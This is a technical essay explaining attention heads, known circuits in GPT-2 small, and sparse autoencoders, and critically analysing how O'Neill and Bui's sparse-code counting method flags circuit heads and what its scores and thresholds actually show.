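# Using sparse autoencoders on attention-head outputs to find the heads involved in a task, and what the codes prove

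## What are attention heads, circuits and sparse autoencoders?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. In a language model, many of these parts are attention heads, which copy information from earlier words in a text to the current one. Even a small model has more than a hundred heads, and each one learns its function during training, so researchers who want to know how the model performs a task have to find out which heads are involved.

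In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) proposed a quick way to find the heads involved in a task. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, on the heads' outputs and used it to reduce each output to a single whole number. They then flagged the heads that produced certain numbers only on prompts calling for the task. To judge how strongly a flag suggests that a head is involved, one needs to know what a head does.

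### What a head computes

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each token, which one comes next. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

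Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention heads do the adding. MLPs transform each token's vector separately, while attention heads move information between tokens. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied more than most, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for 144 heads in total. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

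Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query of the current token with the key of every token up to that point and turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \quad j \le i$$

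Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that the weights add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens, for instance, give the first token about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. To "attend to" a token just means to give it a large weight. The weights mix the values, and a last matrix turns the mixture into a vector as wide as the residual stream:

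$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i$$

The vector $h_i$ is the head output. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to $x_i$. The formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer. Papers use the term "head output" somewhat loosely. For example, O'Neill and Bui's formula for a head's output gives $r_i$, but they say the vectors have the width of the residual stream, which is the width of $h_i$, not $r_i$.

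The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head attends, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two halves are separable. If the attention weights are recorded in one run of the model and held fixed in a second, each head's output is a linear function of the vectors it copies from. A head's output can differ between two prompts because the head attended to a different token or because the same token carried different content, and it may not be possible to tell which from the vector alone.

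### Circuits and the IOI task

Attention heads rarely do anything interesting alone. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with their connections, that carries out a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. In the prompt "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", the next word should be "Sam", the name that has occurred only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

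Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and identified 26 heads in seven classes. The table applies their account to the Elon sentence.

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "Elon" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "Elon" | first "Elon" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "Elon" | "and" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "Elon" |
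| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Sam" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Sam" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

At the second "Elon", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first one and record that the name has occurred before, and where. The induction heads add much the same information indirectly. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. At a token that has occurred before, they attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, which here is "and". They can find "and" because a previous-token head has already added information about "Elon" to the residual stream at that position.

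The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the record to the final "to", where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to both occurrences of "Elon". The name-mover heads attend to "Sam" instead and copy it, which raises its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The negative name-mover heads also attend to "Sam" but lower its logit. It is unclear why a model would learn this, but Wang and colleagues speculate that it limits the loss when the prediction is wrong.

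The step from S-inhibition to name-mover heads has good experimental support. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which both the position and the identity of the repeated name were reversed. The right name's logit minus the wrong name's fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name now led by about as much as the right one had. Position had the larger effect, since reversing it alone gave −0.99, while reversing identity alone gave 1.77.

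The circuit's boundaries are less clear. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name-mover heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these to the circuit as backup name-mover heads, using a 2% cutoff on effect size, and they describe the choice as arbitrary. The circuit reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside it is disabled, but a targeted search still found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than it hurt the full model. Later researchers nonetheless use the list of 26 heads as a reference for grading automatic methods, even though about a third of the list is backup heads, which do little of the copying on an ordinary prompt.

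IOI remains a popular test case. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models only on IOI and found that a model with two layers and one head per layer performed about as well as one with more heads. Much of the complexity of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit therefore probably exists because the model also has to do many other tasks.

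The greater-than task also has a reference circuit that recurs in this literature. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should exceed 32. In the paper's circuit, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 pass the start year to the last token, and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. This circuit alone keeps 89.5% of the model's performance.

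The prompt in the docstring task contains a Python function with the arguments `page`, `names` and `size`, followed by a partial description of the function that covers `page` and `names`. The correct next argument name is `size`. The reference circuit for this task comes from a four-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs. Earlier heads locate the argument before the answer, and two heads in the last layer copy the answer.

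### Ablation and activation patching

The evidence for all of these circuits comes from interventions. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how far performance falls. The simplest version sets a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. These sentences have the grammar of IOI but no right answer. The average keeps information that is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that the head is copying some name, but not which name it is copying.

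Activation patching replaces an activation from one prompt with an activation from another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts and stores the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and token replaced by the stored one. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the stored activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation as other names for the technique. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the swap to one route through the model, for example from a given head to the queries of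 the name-mover heads, so that effects through other routes are excluded.

Patching takes many runs of the model because each patch tests one component on one pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs, and path patching takes at least two runs per head and pair, so one sweep over 144 heads needs more than 57,000 runs. They needed a new sweep for each stage of the circuit, followed by manual work on what the newly found heads do. Hanna and colleagues cut their dataset from 10,000 sentences to 490 for patching to save computation. Backup heads show that removing heads one at a time can miss things, but testing every combination would take far more runs, since a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

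*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates part of this work by running the patching experiments systematically. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC treats the model as a graph of components and connections and works back from the output to the input, discarding connections the task does not need. The user still has to choose how to measure damage and how much to allow, and O'Neill and Bui say existing methods take hours to run. Their own method flags heads without any interventions, which is its main advantage but also the reason to ask what its flags prove.

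### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an intermediate layer. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), only a few entries of that layer should be active at once. Given an activation vector $a$, such as a head output, the encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those strengths. In the standard form that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out:

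$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary. If only entries 3 and 5 are active, with strengths 3.1 and 0.4, the reconstruction is 3.1 times direction 3 plus 0.4 times direction 5, plus a constant. (O'Neill and Bui would keep only the "3", the index of the most active feature. That is the code.) Training minimises

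$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_j |f_j|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the input and its copy. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the total strength of the features. Without this penalty, an SAE could copy its input well without disentangling anything. If $\alpha$ is too high, the SAE drops information needed to reconstruct the input.

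SAEs appeal to researchers because individual neurons are hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to unrelated things; Shu and colleagues cite one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by making each concept a direction spread over many neurons. Each neuron then responds to a mix of concepts. An SAE with more dictionary entries than the vector has dimensions might give each concept its own entry, and the sparsity penalty encourages this.

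Attention heads can also be polysemantic, meaning that one head does several unrelated jobs on different inputs. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected the ten SAE features most closely tied to each head of GPT-2 small. They found only 14 heads whose features all seemed related, and from this they estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. The estimate is rough because it relies on human judgement of only ten features per head. It also depends on the SAE, so they checked one case without it. They wrote some prompts that call for copying a digit from earlier in the text and others that call for completing a web address, then ablated each head of layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks. Head 10.2 is also one of Wang and colleagues' backup name-mover heads.

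A head can belong to two circuits without being polysemantic. Heads 5.5 and 6.9, for example, belong to the reference circuits for both IOI and greater-than, but they seem to do the same job in each. The greater-than prompt repeats the century, "17", and the start year follows the first "17", so ordinary induction would make a head attend to that year.

So a researcher can learn rather little from the label "head 10.2" about what the head is doing on a given prompt, and might learn more from a feature. O'Neill and Bui, however, use 200 features for vectors of 768 numbers in their main experiments, because they treat the SAE as a way to compress head outputs. The argument from superposition supports large dictionaries and does not automatically apply to a small one.

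### ROC AUC

Researchers usually use ROC AUC to measure how well a method's scores separate the heads in a reference circuit from the rest. ROC AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen circuit head above a randomly chosen head outside the circuit.

Suppose a model has five heads. Two belong to the circuit and score 0.9 and 0.4. The others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each circuit head with each of the others gives six pairs, and the circuit head scores higher in all but one, where 0.4 is paired with 0.6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which O'Neill and Bui use. They lower the cutoff for flagging a head step by step, plot the share of circuit heads flagged against the share of other heads flagged, and measure the area under the curve.

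The AUC covers every cutoff, so it does not depend on choosing a good one. However, it can make a method look more accurate than it is. With 26 circuit heads among 144, a cutoff that catches 80% of the circuit and wrongly flags 10% of the other heads looks excellent on the curve. But that cutoff flags about 21 heads correctly and 12 wrongly, so more than a third of the flagged heads are outside the circuit.

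## How are heads picked out from their sparse codes?

O'Neill and Bui's method needs two sets of prompts for a task. On positive prompts, the model has to use the circuit to answer. Negative prompts are near-copies with no correct answer, such as "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Andrej gave the model to" for IOI. With 250 prompts of each kind, the procedure for GPT-2 small is:

1. Run the model on all 500 prompts and store the output of each of the 144 heads at every token.
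2. Average each head's outputs over the tokens of a prompt, which leaves one vector of 768 numbers per head and prompt.
3. Train a single SAE, with 200 features and a sparsity penalty of 0.02, on the vectors from five positive and five negative prompts.
4. Pass the vectors from all the prompts through the encoder and keep only the code (the index of the most active feature) for each head and prompt.
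5. Count each head's positive-only codes, meaning codes that it produces on at least one positive prompt and on no negative prompt.
6. Apply softmax to the 144 counts.
7. Flag every head whose softmax value exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

The whole procedure usually takes less than 15 seconds. Without interventions, everything depends on what the count picks up.

### Averaging over tokens

Averaging gives every head one vector per prompt, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which tokens matter. But it discards all information about position, as O'Neill and Bui acknowledge. This loss matters for IOI, where the name-mover heads, for example, copy names at the final "to".

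If each word and the comma count as one token, the Elon sentence has 13 tokens. Its negative version first differs at the ninth, where "Andrej" replaces "Elon". Heads can't attend to later tokens, so a head's first eight outputs are identical in the two prompts. Only the last five tokens can make the averages differ, and averaging divides a change at the final "to" alone by 13.

Averaging over tokens and keeping only the largest feature can hide what a head does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on positive prompts a head writes 10 units of feature 3 at the final token and 1 unit of feature 5 at each of the other 12. The average contains 10/13 ≈ 0.77 units of feature 3 and 12/13 ≈ 0.92 units of feature 5, so the code is 5. If the head writes only feature 5 on negative prompts, its code is 5 there too. Because the two codes match, the head scores zero even though it responds strongly to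 the task.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much pooling over tokens matters for attribution methods, a different family that estimates how much the model's answer depends on each connection between components. These methods usually add up each connection's estimates over all tokens. Estimates with opposite signs can then cancel, and small effects at many tokens can outweigh a large effect at one. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections differed between rankings with and without cancellation, compared with only 3.9% between rankings from different subsets of the data. Ranking connections by their largest estimate instead of their total changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

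These percentages describe attribution scores, so they aren't direct evidence about codes. But averaged vectors can have the same two problems, and the hypothetical head above has the second.

Evidence from a simpler copying task also suggests that a single token can matter far more than the rest. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) patched the residual stream one token at a time in five open language models from the Pythia family. At the layer where patching worked best, they tried 14 positions, and only patching the last one, where the model makes its prediction, ever switched the answer to the other prompt's answer. Earlier layers may well be different, since the information has to reach the last token.

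One could easily keep some of the position information. Wang and colleagues identified five token roles in IOI prompts: the name that is the answer, the first and second occurrences of the repeated name, the token after the first occurrence, and the final token. Taking a head's output at each of these would give the head five codes per prompt. Someone would have to work out the roles for every new task, although Haklay and colleagues had a language model divide prompts into such roles and got circuits about as faithful as with roles defined by hand.

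### From vectors to codes

The SAE trains on only 1,440 vectors, one for each of 144 heads on each of ten prompts, and it uses the same 200 features for every head in the model. O'Neill and Bui used so few prompts because adding more made detection worse on both GPT-2 tasks. This suggests that the method doesn't rely on the SAE learning features that describe head outputs in general.

Because the encoder and decoder share their weights and every feature's direction has length 1, a feature's strength is, apart from a constant, how far the head output extends in that direction. Strengths are therefore comparable across features, and the code is roughly the index of the dictionary direction along which the head output extends furthest. O'Neill and Bui compare this to vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. Vector quantisation is trained with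 this replacement in place, whereas this SAE is trained with all its feature strengths, not just the index of the strongest feature.

Keeping only the index discards those strengths. If features 3 and 5 are almost equally active, a tiny change in the head output can change the code. But feature 3 can fall from 3.1 to 0.5 without changing the code, as long as it remains the most active. O'Neill and Bui plotted the most common positive code for three heads in the IOI circuit (7.9, 10.7 and 11.9) and found that the feature was consistently more active on positive prompts than on negative ones. Such a difference affects the score only if it changes which feature is most active.

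### What the count rewards

Let $P$ be the set of codes that a head produces on positive prompts and $N$ the set that it produces on negative prompts. The head's score is the number of codes in $P$ that are not in $N$:

$$u = |P \setminus N|$$

The following two heads are invented.

| Head | Codes on positive prompts | Codes on negative prompts | Score | Score divided by all codes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
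| A | 12 | 7 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3/6 = 1/2 |

Head A's code is always enough to tell which kind of prompt the model was given. Head B ranks higher even though its code 4 occurs on both kinds.

Head B could be almost useless as an indicator. The score ignores how often a code occurs, so head B would still get 3 if it produced code 4 on 247 of the 250 positive prompts and codes 1, 2 and 3 once each. The count is higher for heads whose output varies a lot across positive prompts. A score based on how well the code predicts the kind of prompt would rank head A first.

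A head with varied output can still be in the circuit. A name-mover head, for example, copies different names on different prompts, so one might expect it to produce many codes when there is a name to copy. O'Neill and Bui hypothesize more generally that the SAE assigns many codes to active heads, and that active heads are more likely to be in the circuit. They base this on small transformers that they compiled from known programs. They made the negative examples by directly corrupting the heads' internal vectors. Even if the hypothesis is right, a head can be active and varied for reasons unrelated to the task.

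To account for this, O'Neill and Bui tried dividing the score by the number of different codes the head produces across all prompts, $|P \cup N|$. They reasoned that a head with many codes on both kinds of prompt is simply a varied head. Division made little difference, slightly lowering the ROC AUC on IOI and docstring and slightly raising it on greater-than.

The invented heads suggest that division only partly solves the problem. It gives heads A and B the same score, 1/2, even though only head A separates the prompts. A head with four codes on positive prompts and a single, different code on negative ones would score 4/5. It would rank above head A because its output varies more on positive prompts, even though both heads separate the prompts perfectly.

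### How many positive-only codes arise by chance

Some codes will be positive-only by luck, and it is easy to work out roughly how many. (The calculation below is not in O'Neill and Bui's paper.) Suppose a head picks evenly and at random from $K$ codes, regardless of the kind of prompt, and there are $n$ prompts of each kind. The chance that a given code is missing from all $n$ negative prompts is $(1-1/K)^n$. The chance that it occurs on at least one positive prompt is $1-(1-1/K)^n$. Multiplying the two and adding up over all $K$ codes gives the expected number of positive-only codes:

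$$K\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^n\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^n$$

| Codes the head uses ($K$) | 10 prompts of each kind | 250 of each kind | 1,000 of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | 0.3 | less than 0.1 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 7.4 | less than 0.1 |
| 200 | 9.3 | 41 | 1.3 |

At 250 prompts of each kind, a head that uses all 200 codes at random gets about 41 positive-only codes, while one that uses only 50 gets almost none. Head A, the perfect separator, gets 1 however many prompts there are. So a high count could reflect the task or just the number of codes the head uses.

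Dividing by the total number of codes used helps less when there are few prompts. For the head with 200 codes, the divided score is about 0.22 with 250 prompts of each kind, well below head A's 1/2. With 10 prompts of each kind, it is about 0.49, almost the same as the perfect separator's score.

Real heads use their codes unevenly. A head might produce two or three codes on most prompts and many others only once or twice each. Applying the same reasoning to each code separately shows that rare codes are the ones likely to be positive-only by luck. With 250 prompts of each kind, this will practically never happen to a code that occurs on 10% of prompts. The chance is highest, at 1 in 4, for a code that occurs about once in 360 prompts. So if a head's codes have nothing to do with the kind of prompt, its expected number of positive-only codes is at most a quarter of the dictionary, or 50 for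 an SAE with 200 features. The exact number depends on how often the head produces each code, which one could take into account by shuffling the labels on the prompts and counting again.

O'Neill and Bui also found a pattern that chance alone can't explain. If a head's codes were unrelated to the kind of prompt, it should have about as many negative-only codes as positive-only ones. O'Neill and Bui plotted the difference between the two for every head and found that heads with many more positive-only codes were much more likely to be in the reference circuit. This difference is arguably a better score than the number of positive-only codes, because chance adds equally to both counts on average and so cancels out. It would still rank head A low, since head A has one code of each kind and so a difference of zero.

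### Softmax and the threshold

Softmax converts each head's count $u_i$ into:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

This puts the threshold on the same scale, from 0 to 1, for any circuit. It doesn't change the order of the heads, so it doesn't affect the ROC AUC.

O'Neill and Bui also tried applying softmax within each layer, which does change the order. They worried that if only one head in a layer had a positive-only code, and it had just one, that head would get a value of 1.0. In a layer of 12 heads, the value would be about 0.20. Their concern is still reasonable, because a head with 40 positive-only codes would get less than 0.01 if another head in its layer had 45. Softmax over all heads gave a higher ROC AUC on all three tasks.

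O'Neill and Bui chose the threshold for each task that maximised the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged heads that belong to the circuit with the share of the circuit's heads that are flagged. They list these thresholds alongside the best SAE settings for each task, found by a search that no longer fixed the number of features at 200.

| Task | SAE features | Best threshold | Close to | Cut-off in codes below the top head |
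|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 379 | 6.26 × 10⁻¹⁶ | $e^{-35}$ | 35 |
| Greater-than | 246 | 1.71 × 10⁻¹⁵ | $e^{-34}$ | 34 |
| Docstring | 270 | 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ | $e^{-16}$ | 16 |

The two right-hand columns follow from the formula but are not in the paper. If the top head leads the others by several codes, the sum in the denominator is almost equal to the top head's term, $e^{u_{\max}}$. The softmax value of any other head is then close to $e^{-(u_{\max}-u_i)}$, so it depends only on how many codes the head is behind. A head 35 codes behind gets about $e^{-35}$.

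All three thresholds are within 1% of a whole power of $e$, which would happen about once in 125,000 tries if thresholds were spread at random on a logarithmic scale. Softmax over the raw counts would explain this, because the counts differ by whole numbers, so the ratios between their softmax values are whole powers of $e$. The divided scores can't explain it, because they lie between 0 and 1, and softmax over 144 numbers in that range can't produce a value below 0.0025. It therefore seems very likely that the thresholds apply to raw counts and amount to a rule such as "flag every head within 35 codes of the top head".

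Since a head can be 35 codes behind the top head on IOI, the top head must have at least 35 positive-only codes, meaning codes that never occur on negative prompts. The heads at the top of the ranking have dozens of these codes, rather than a single code that means "IOI".

O'Neill and Bui point out that the best thresholds for IOI and greater-than are nearly the same, and they suggest that one threshold might work for any circuit. This is doubtful. The two tasks use the same model and the same number of prompts, so we should expect some agreement in the size of their counts. Docstring uses a smaller model, and its best threshold is about 180 million times as high. That ratio corresponds to a difference of only 19 codes, but it still means that docstring's threshold flags heads up to 16 codes behind, while the other two flag heads up to 35 behind.

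A more basic problem is that the IOI threshold depends on the number of prompts. With 10 positive prompts, no head can have more than 10 positive-only codes, so every head is within 35 codes of the top and the threshold flags all 144. Ranking the heads can still work with a sample that small. O'Neill and Bui found that 10 prompts of each kind are enough for counting on IOI and docstring, as measured by ROC AUC, though greater-than needs the full 250.

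The threshold also depends heavily on the top head. If that head had 10 more positive-only codes, every other head would fall 10 codes further behind, and some would drop out of the predicted circuit even though their own outputs hadn't changed. Finding the best F1 score also requires a reference circuit, so a researcher with a new task can't repeat the search. I expect a cut-off based on each head's own chance level to carry over to new tasks better than a fixed value of $\theta$.

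### Counting pairs of codes

O'Neill and Bui also have a version for pairs of heads, which can detect cases that the single-head count misses. For example, two heads might each produce codes 1 and 2 on both kinds of prompt, but always match on positive prompts and always differ on negative ones. Neither head has any positive-only codes, but the combinations (1, 1) and (2, 2) occur only on positive prompts.

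The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. For each pair, the method records which codes occur together on each prompt and keeps the combinations that occur on positive prompts and never on negative ones. O'Neill and Bui's formula then adds up how often these combinations occur, not how many different ones there are. The method ranks the pairs by this total, keeps the top $k$, and gives each head one point for each of those pairs it belongs to. A cutoff is necessary because every head belongs to 143 pairs, so keeping them all would give every head the same number of points. The method then applies softmax and a threshold to the points, as before.

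Adding up frequencies changes the ranking substantially. Head A produces code 12 on every positive prompt and never on a negative one, so any combination that includes this code occurs only on positive prompts. Every pair that contains head A therefore gets the maximum total of 250. This puts head A at the top of the ranking, whereas it ranks below head B in the single-head version.

Unfortunately, chance is a much bigger problem here. If two heads each pick evenly and independently from $K$ codes, there are $K^2$ possible combinations, and most of those that occur on a positive prompt will be missing from the negative prompts simply because there are so many. The expected total is:

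$$n\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K^2}\right)^n$$

With 250 prompts of each kind, the expected total is about 248 for a pair of heads that use 200 codes each. For a pair that use 50 each, it is 226, or 90% of the maximum, though a single head that uses 50 codes at random gets almost nothing in the single-head version. Even with 10 codes each, the expected total is 20. Real heads respond to the same prompt and so aren't independent, which should make combinations repeat more often and lower these totals, but it's hard to say by how much.

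The paper isn't consistent about $k$. In the description of the method, $k$ is half of all head pairs. In the results, it is half of all co-occurrences, or a quarter in a table of results with fixed settings. This may not matter much, since O'Neill and Bui found nearly the same ROC AUC for most values of $k$ apart from the extremes.

O'Neill and Bui call this version "edge-level" identification, by analogy with methods such as ACDC that test the connections between components. The name is misleading, because two heads can have related codes without either one receiving the other's output. O'Neill and Bui's illustration uses a model with one layer, where no head can receive anything from another. By default, their circuit diagrams draw a line from every head in one layer to every head in the next, regardless of the codes.

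## What does comparing positive and negative prompts isolate?

The count of positive-only codes relies on the inference that, if two sets of prompts differ only in whether the model can do the task, a head whose codes differ between the sets has something to do with the task. O'Neill and Bui expect heads that process what the sets have in common to produce the same codes on both.

The inference holds only if the prompts don't differ in any other way that affects the heads. The circuit must also be inactive on the negative prompts, and the model mustn't start a different computation in its place. The count partly protects against a different computation, because it excludes codes that a head produces only on negative prompts.

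We can't use O'Neill and Bui's compiled transformers to test whether prompts switch a circuit off, because each model does a single task on every input. That is why O'Neill and Bui had to corrupt the internal vectors instead. IOI is a better test, since we know roughly what each head in the circuit does.

### A third name in the IOI prompt

There is good evidence that replacing the second "Elon" with "Andrej" removes the most important cue. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" into IOI prompts so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. Performance didn't fall when the inserted sentence repeated the name that already occurred twice, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the drop.

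Removing the cue doesn't stop every head in the circuit, however. The last column of the table is a prediction based on Wang and colleagues' account of the heads, not a measurement.

| Class | Behaviour on the negative prompt | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2 heads) | Still copy "Elon" to "and" | None at "and" |
| Duplicate-token (3) | Find no earlier "Andrej" | Large |
| Induction (4) | Find no earlier "Andrej" to continue from | Large |
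| S-inhibition (4) | Have no record of a repeated name to carry | Large |
| Name-mover (3) | Copy a mixture of names | Moderate |
| Negative name-mover (2) | Lower the logits of a mixture of names | Moderate |
| Backup name-mover (8) | Varies by head | Unclear |

Only 11 of the 26 heads have a clear reason to change a lot.

The name-mover heads are the most interesting case because they write the answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced the input these heads receive from the S-inhibition heads with the input from three-name sentences, the name-mover heads attended more to the first "Elon" and less to "Sam". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar shift when they added noise to the second occurrence of the repeated name. The name-mover heads' attention to the right name fell from 58% on normal prompts to 26% with the noise,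 when 21% went to the first occurrence of the wrong name.

A name-mover head probably copies names on both kinds of prompt, but copies one name cleanly on positive prompts and a blend on negative ones. Whether its code changes depends on whether the SAE has separate features for the two cases. If the code mostly reflects which name dominates, the same codes will appear in both sets. Even then, with 100 names that each have their own code and 250 prompts of each kind, about seven codes would appear only on positive prompts by chance.

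O'Neill and Bui suggest that negative name-mover heads hedge the model's prediction in case the sentence takes another turn, such as introducing a new person. The negative prompts do introduce a new person. If the suggestion is right, these heads also play a role on negative prompts, and finding them with positive-only codes doesn't show that they are active only on IOI.

The backup heads differ in which names they attend to. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names even on positive prompts, so a third name may hardly affect them. Head 9.7 attends to the second "Elon", so on negative prompts it would presumably attend to "Andrej" instead, and its output would then change simply because the name did.

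O'Neill and Bui treat previous-token heads inconsistently. In one appendix, they expect these heads to behave identically on positive and negative prompts. In another, they count the detection of head 2.2, a previous-token head, as promising evidence that the SAE captures whether a head is on or off. The first view seems right for the step that matters to the circuit, because that step takes place at "and", before the two prompts diverge.

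The method may flag head 2.2 because the positive prompt contains the same name twice. A previous-token head works the same way on both prompts, but on the positive one it copies "Elon" to "and" and later to "gave". Averaged over 13 tokens, its output then contains two parts "Elon", compared with one part "Elon" and one part "Andrej" on the negative prompt. This difference could easily change the most active feature. A head outside the circuit that copies names in the same way would show the same difference.

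Wang and colleagues found the previous-token heads because they changed more of the prompt. They patched in activations from sentences with three new names, so the information at the word "and" changed too. Apart from this, their comparison is close to O'Neill and Bui's, since both contrast a repeated name with three different ones. We should therefore expect some agreement between the codes and the reference circuit, and this agreement is little evidence about heads that both comparisons would miss.

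### Shared heads cancel out

Comparing two prompts can miss components that do the same thing on both. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that determine that the answer is a country.

A head can therefore be involved in a task without being responsible for the difference between the two sets, as with the previous-token heads at "and". Conversely, the output of a head that tracks how many people a text mentions would differ between the IOI sets even if the model didn't use that output to choose a name.

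Some of this cancellation is desirable. Zhang and Nanda describe a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names equally. They argue that it shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit, even though it matters for the output, because it doesn't help the model choose between the names. That seems reasonable, but previous-token heads do help with the choice. Comparing prompts cancels the contributions of both kinds of head, and we can't tell from the codes alone which kind an unflagged head resembles.

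O'Neill and Bui tried to fix this problem by adding "easy negatives", random passages from a large text collection called the Pile, to the SAE's training data. They hoped that heads with a role in both IOI sets, such as detecting names, would then stand out, but the ROC AUC on IOI fell. They suggest that the SAE had to use codes for unrelated material and became worse at separating the two similar sets.

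This may be part of the explanation, but the fix couldn't have worked for heads whose outputs are the same on both sets. Any SAE gives such a head the same codes on both sets, so its score is zero however much other text the SAE is trained on. Adding the random text to the negative set used for counting wouldn't help either, since extra negative prompts can only remove codes from the positive-only list. Finding shared heads would require looking for codes that occur on both IOI sets and never on random text. The fall in AUC is also hard to attribute to the content of the random text, because training the SAE on more IOI prompts also lowered it.

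### Five kinds of negative prompt for greater-than

O'Neill and Bui tested how much the choice of negative prompts matters on the greater-than task. They trained five SAEs for each of five kinds of negative prompts.

| Negative prompts | Example | What differs from the positive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier century | "from the year 1523 to the year 14" | The century no longer repeats |
| Start year 01 | "from the year 1501 to the year 15" | The start year is always 01 |
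| Letters | "from the year 19AB to the year 19" | Letters replace two digits |
| Unrelated text | "I've got a lovely bunch of" and a noun | Almost everything |
| Re-randomised years | Same form, new years and centuries | Only the numbers |

The earlier-century prompts, which O'Neill and Bui use in their main experiments, gave the highest ROC AUC. Start year 01 gave a lower one, and unrelated text did much worse. The AUC on greater-than has a standard deviation of 0.058 between runs at the default settings, so with five runs of each kind, a gap of less than about 0.07 could easily be noise.

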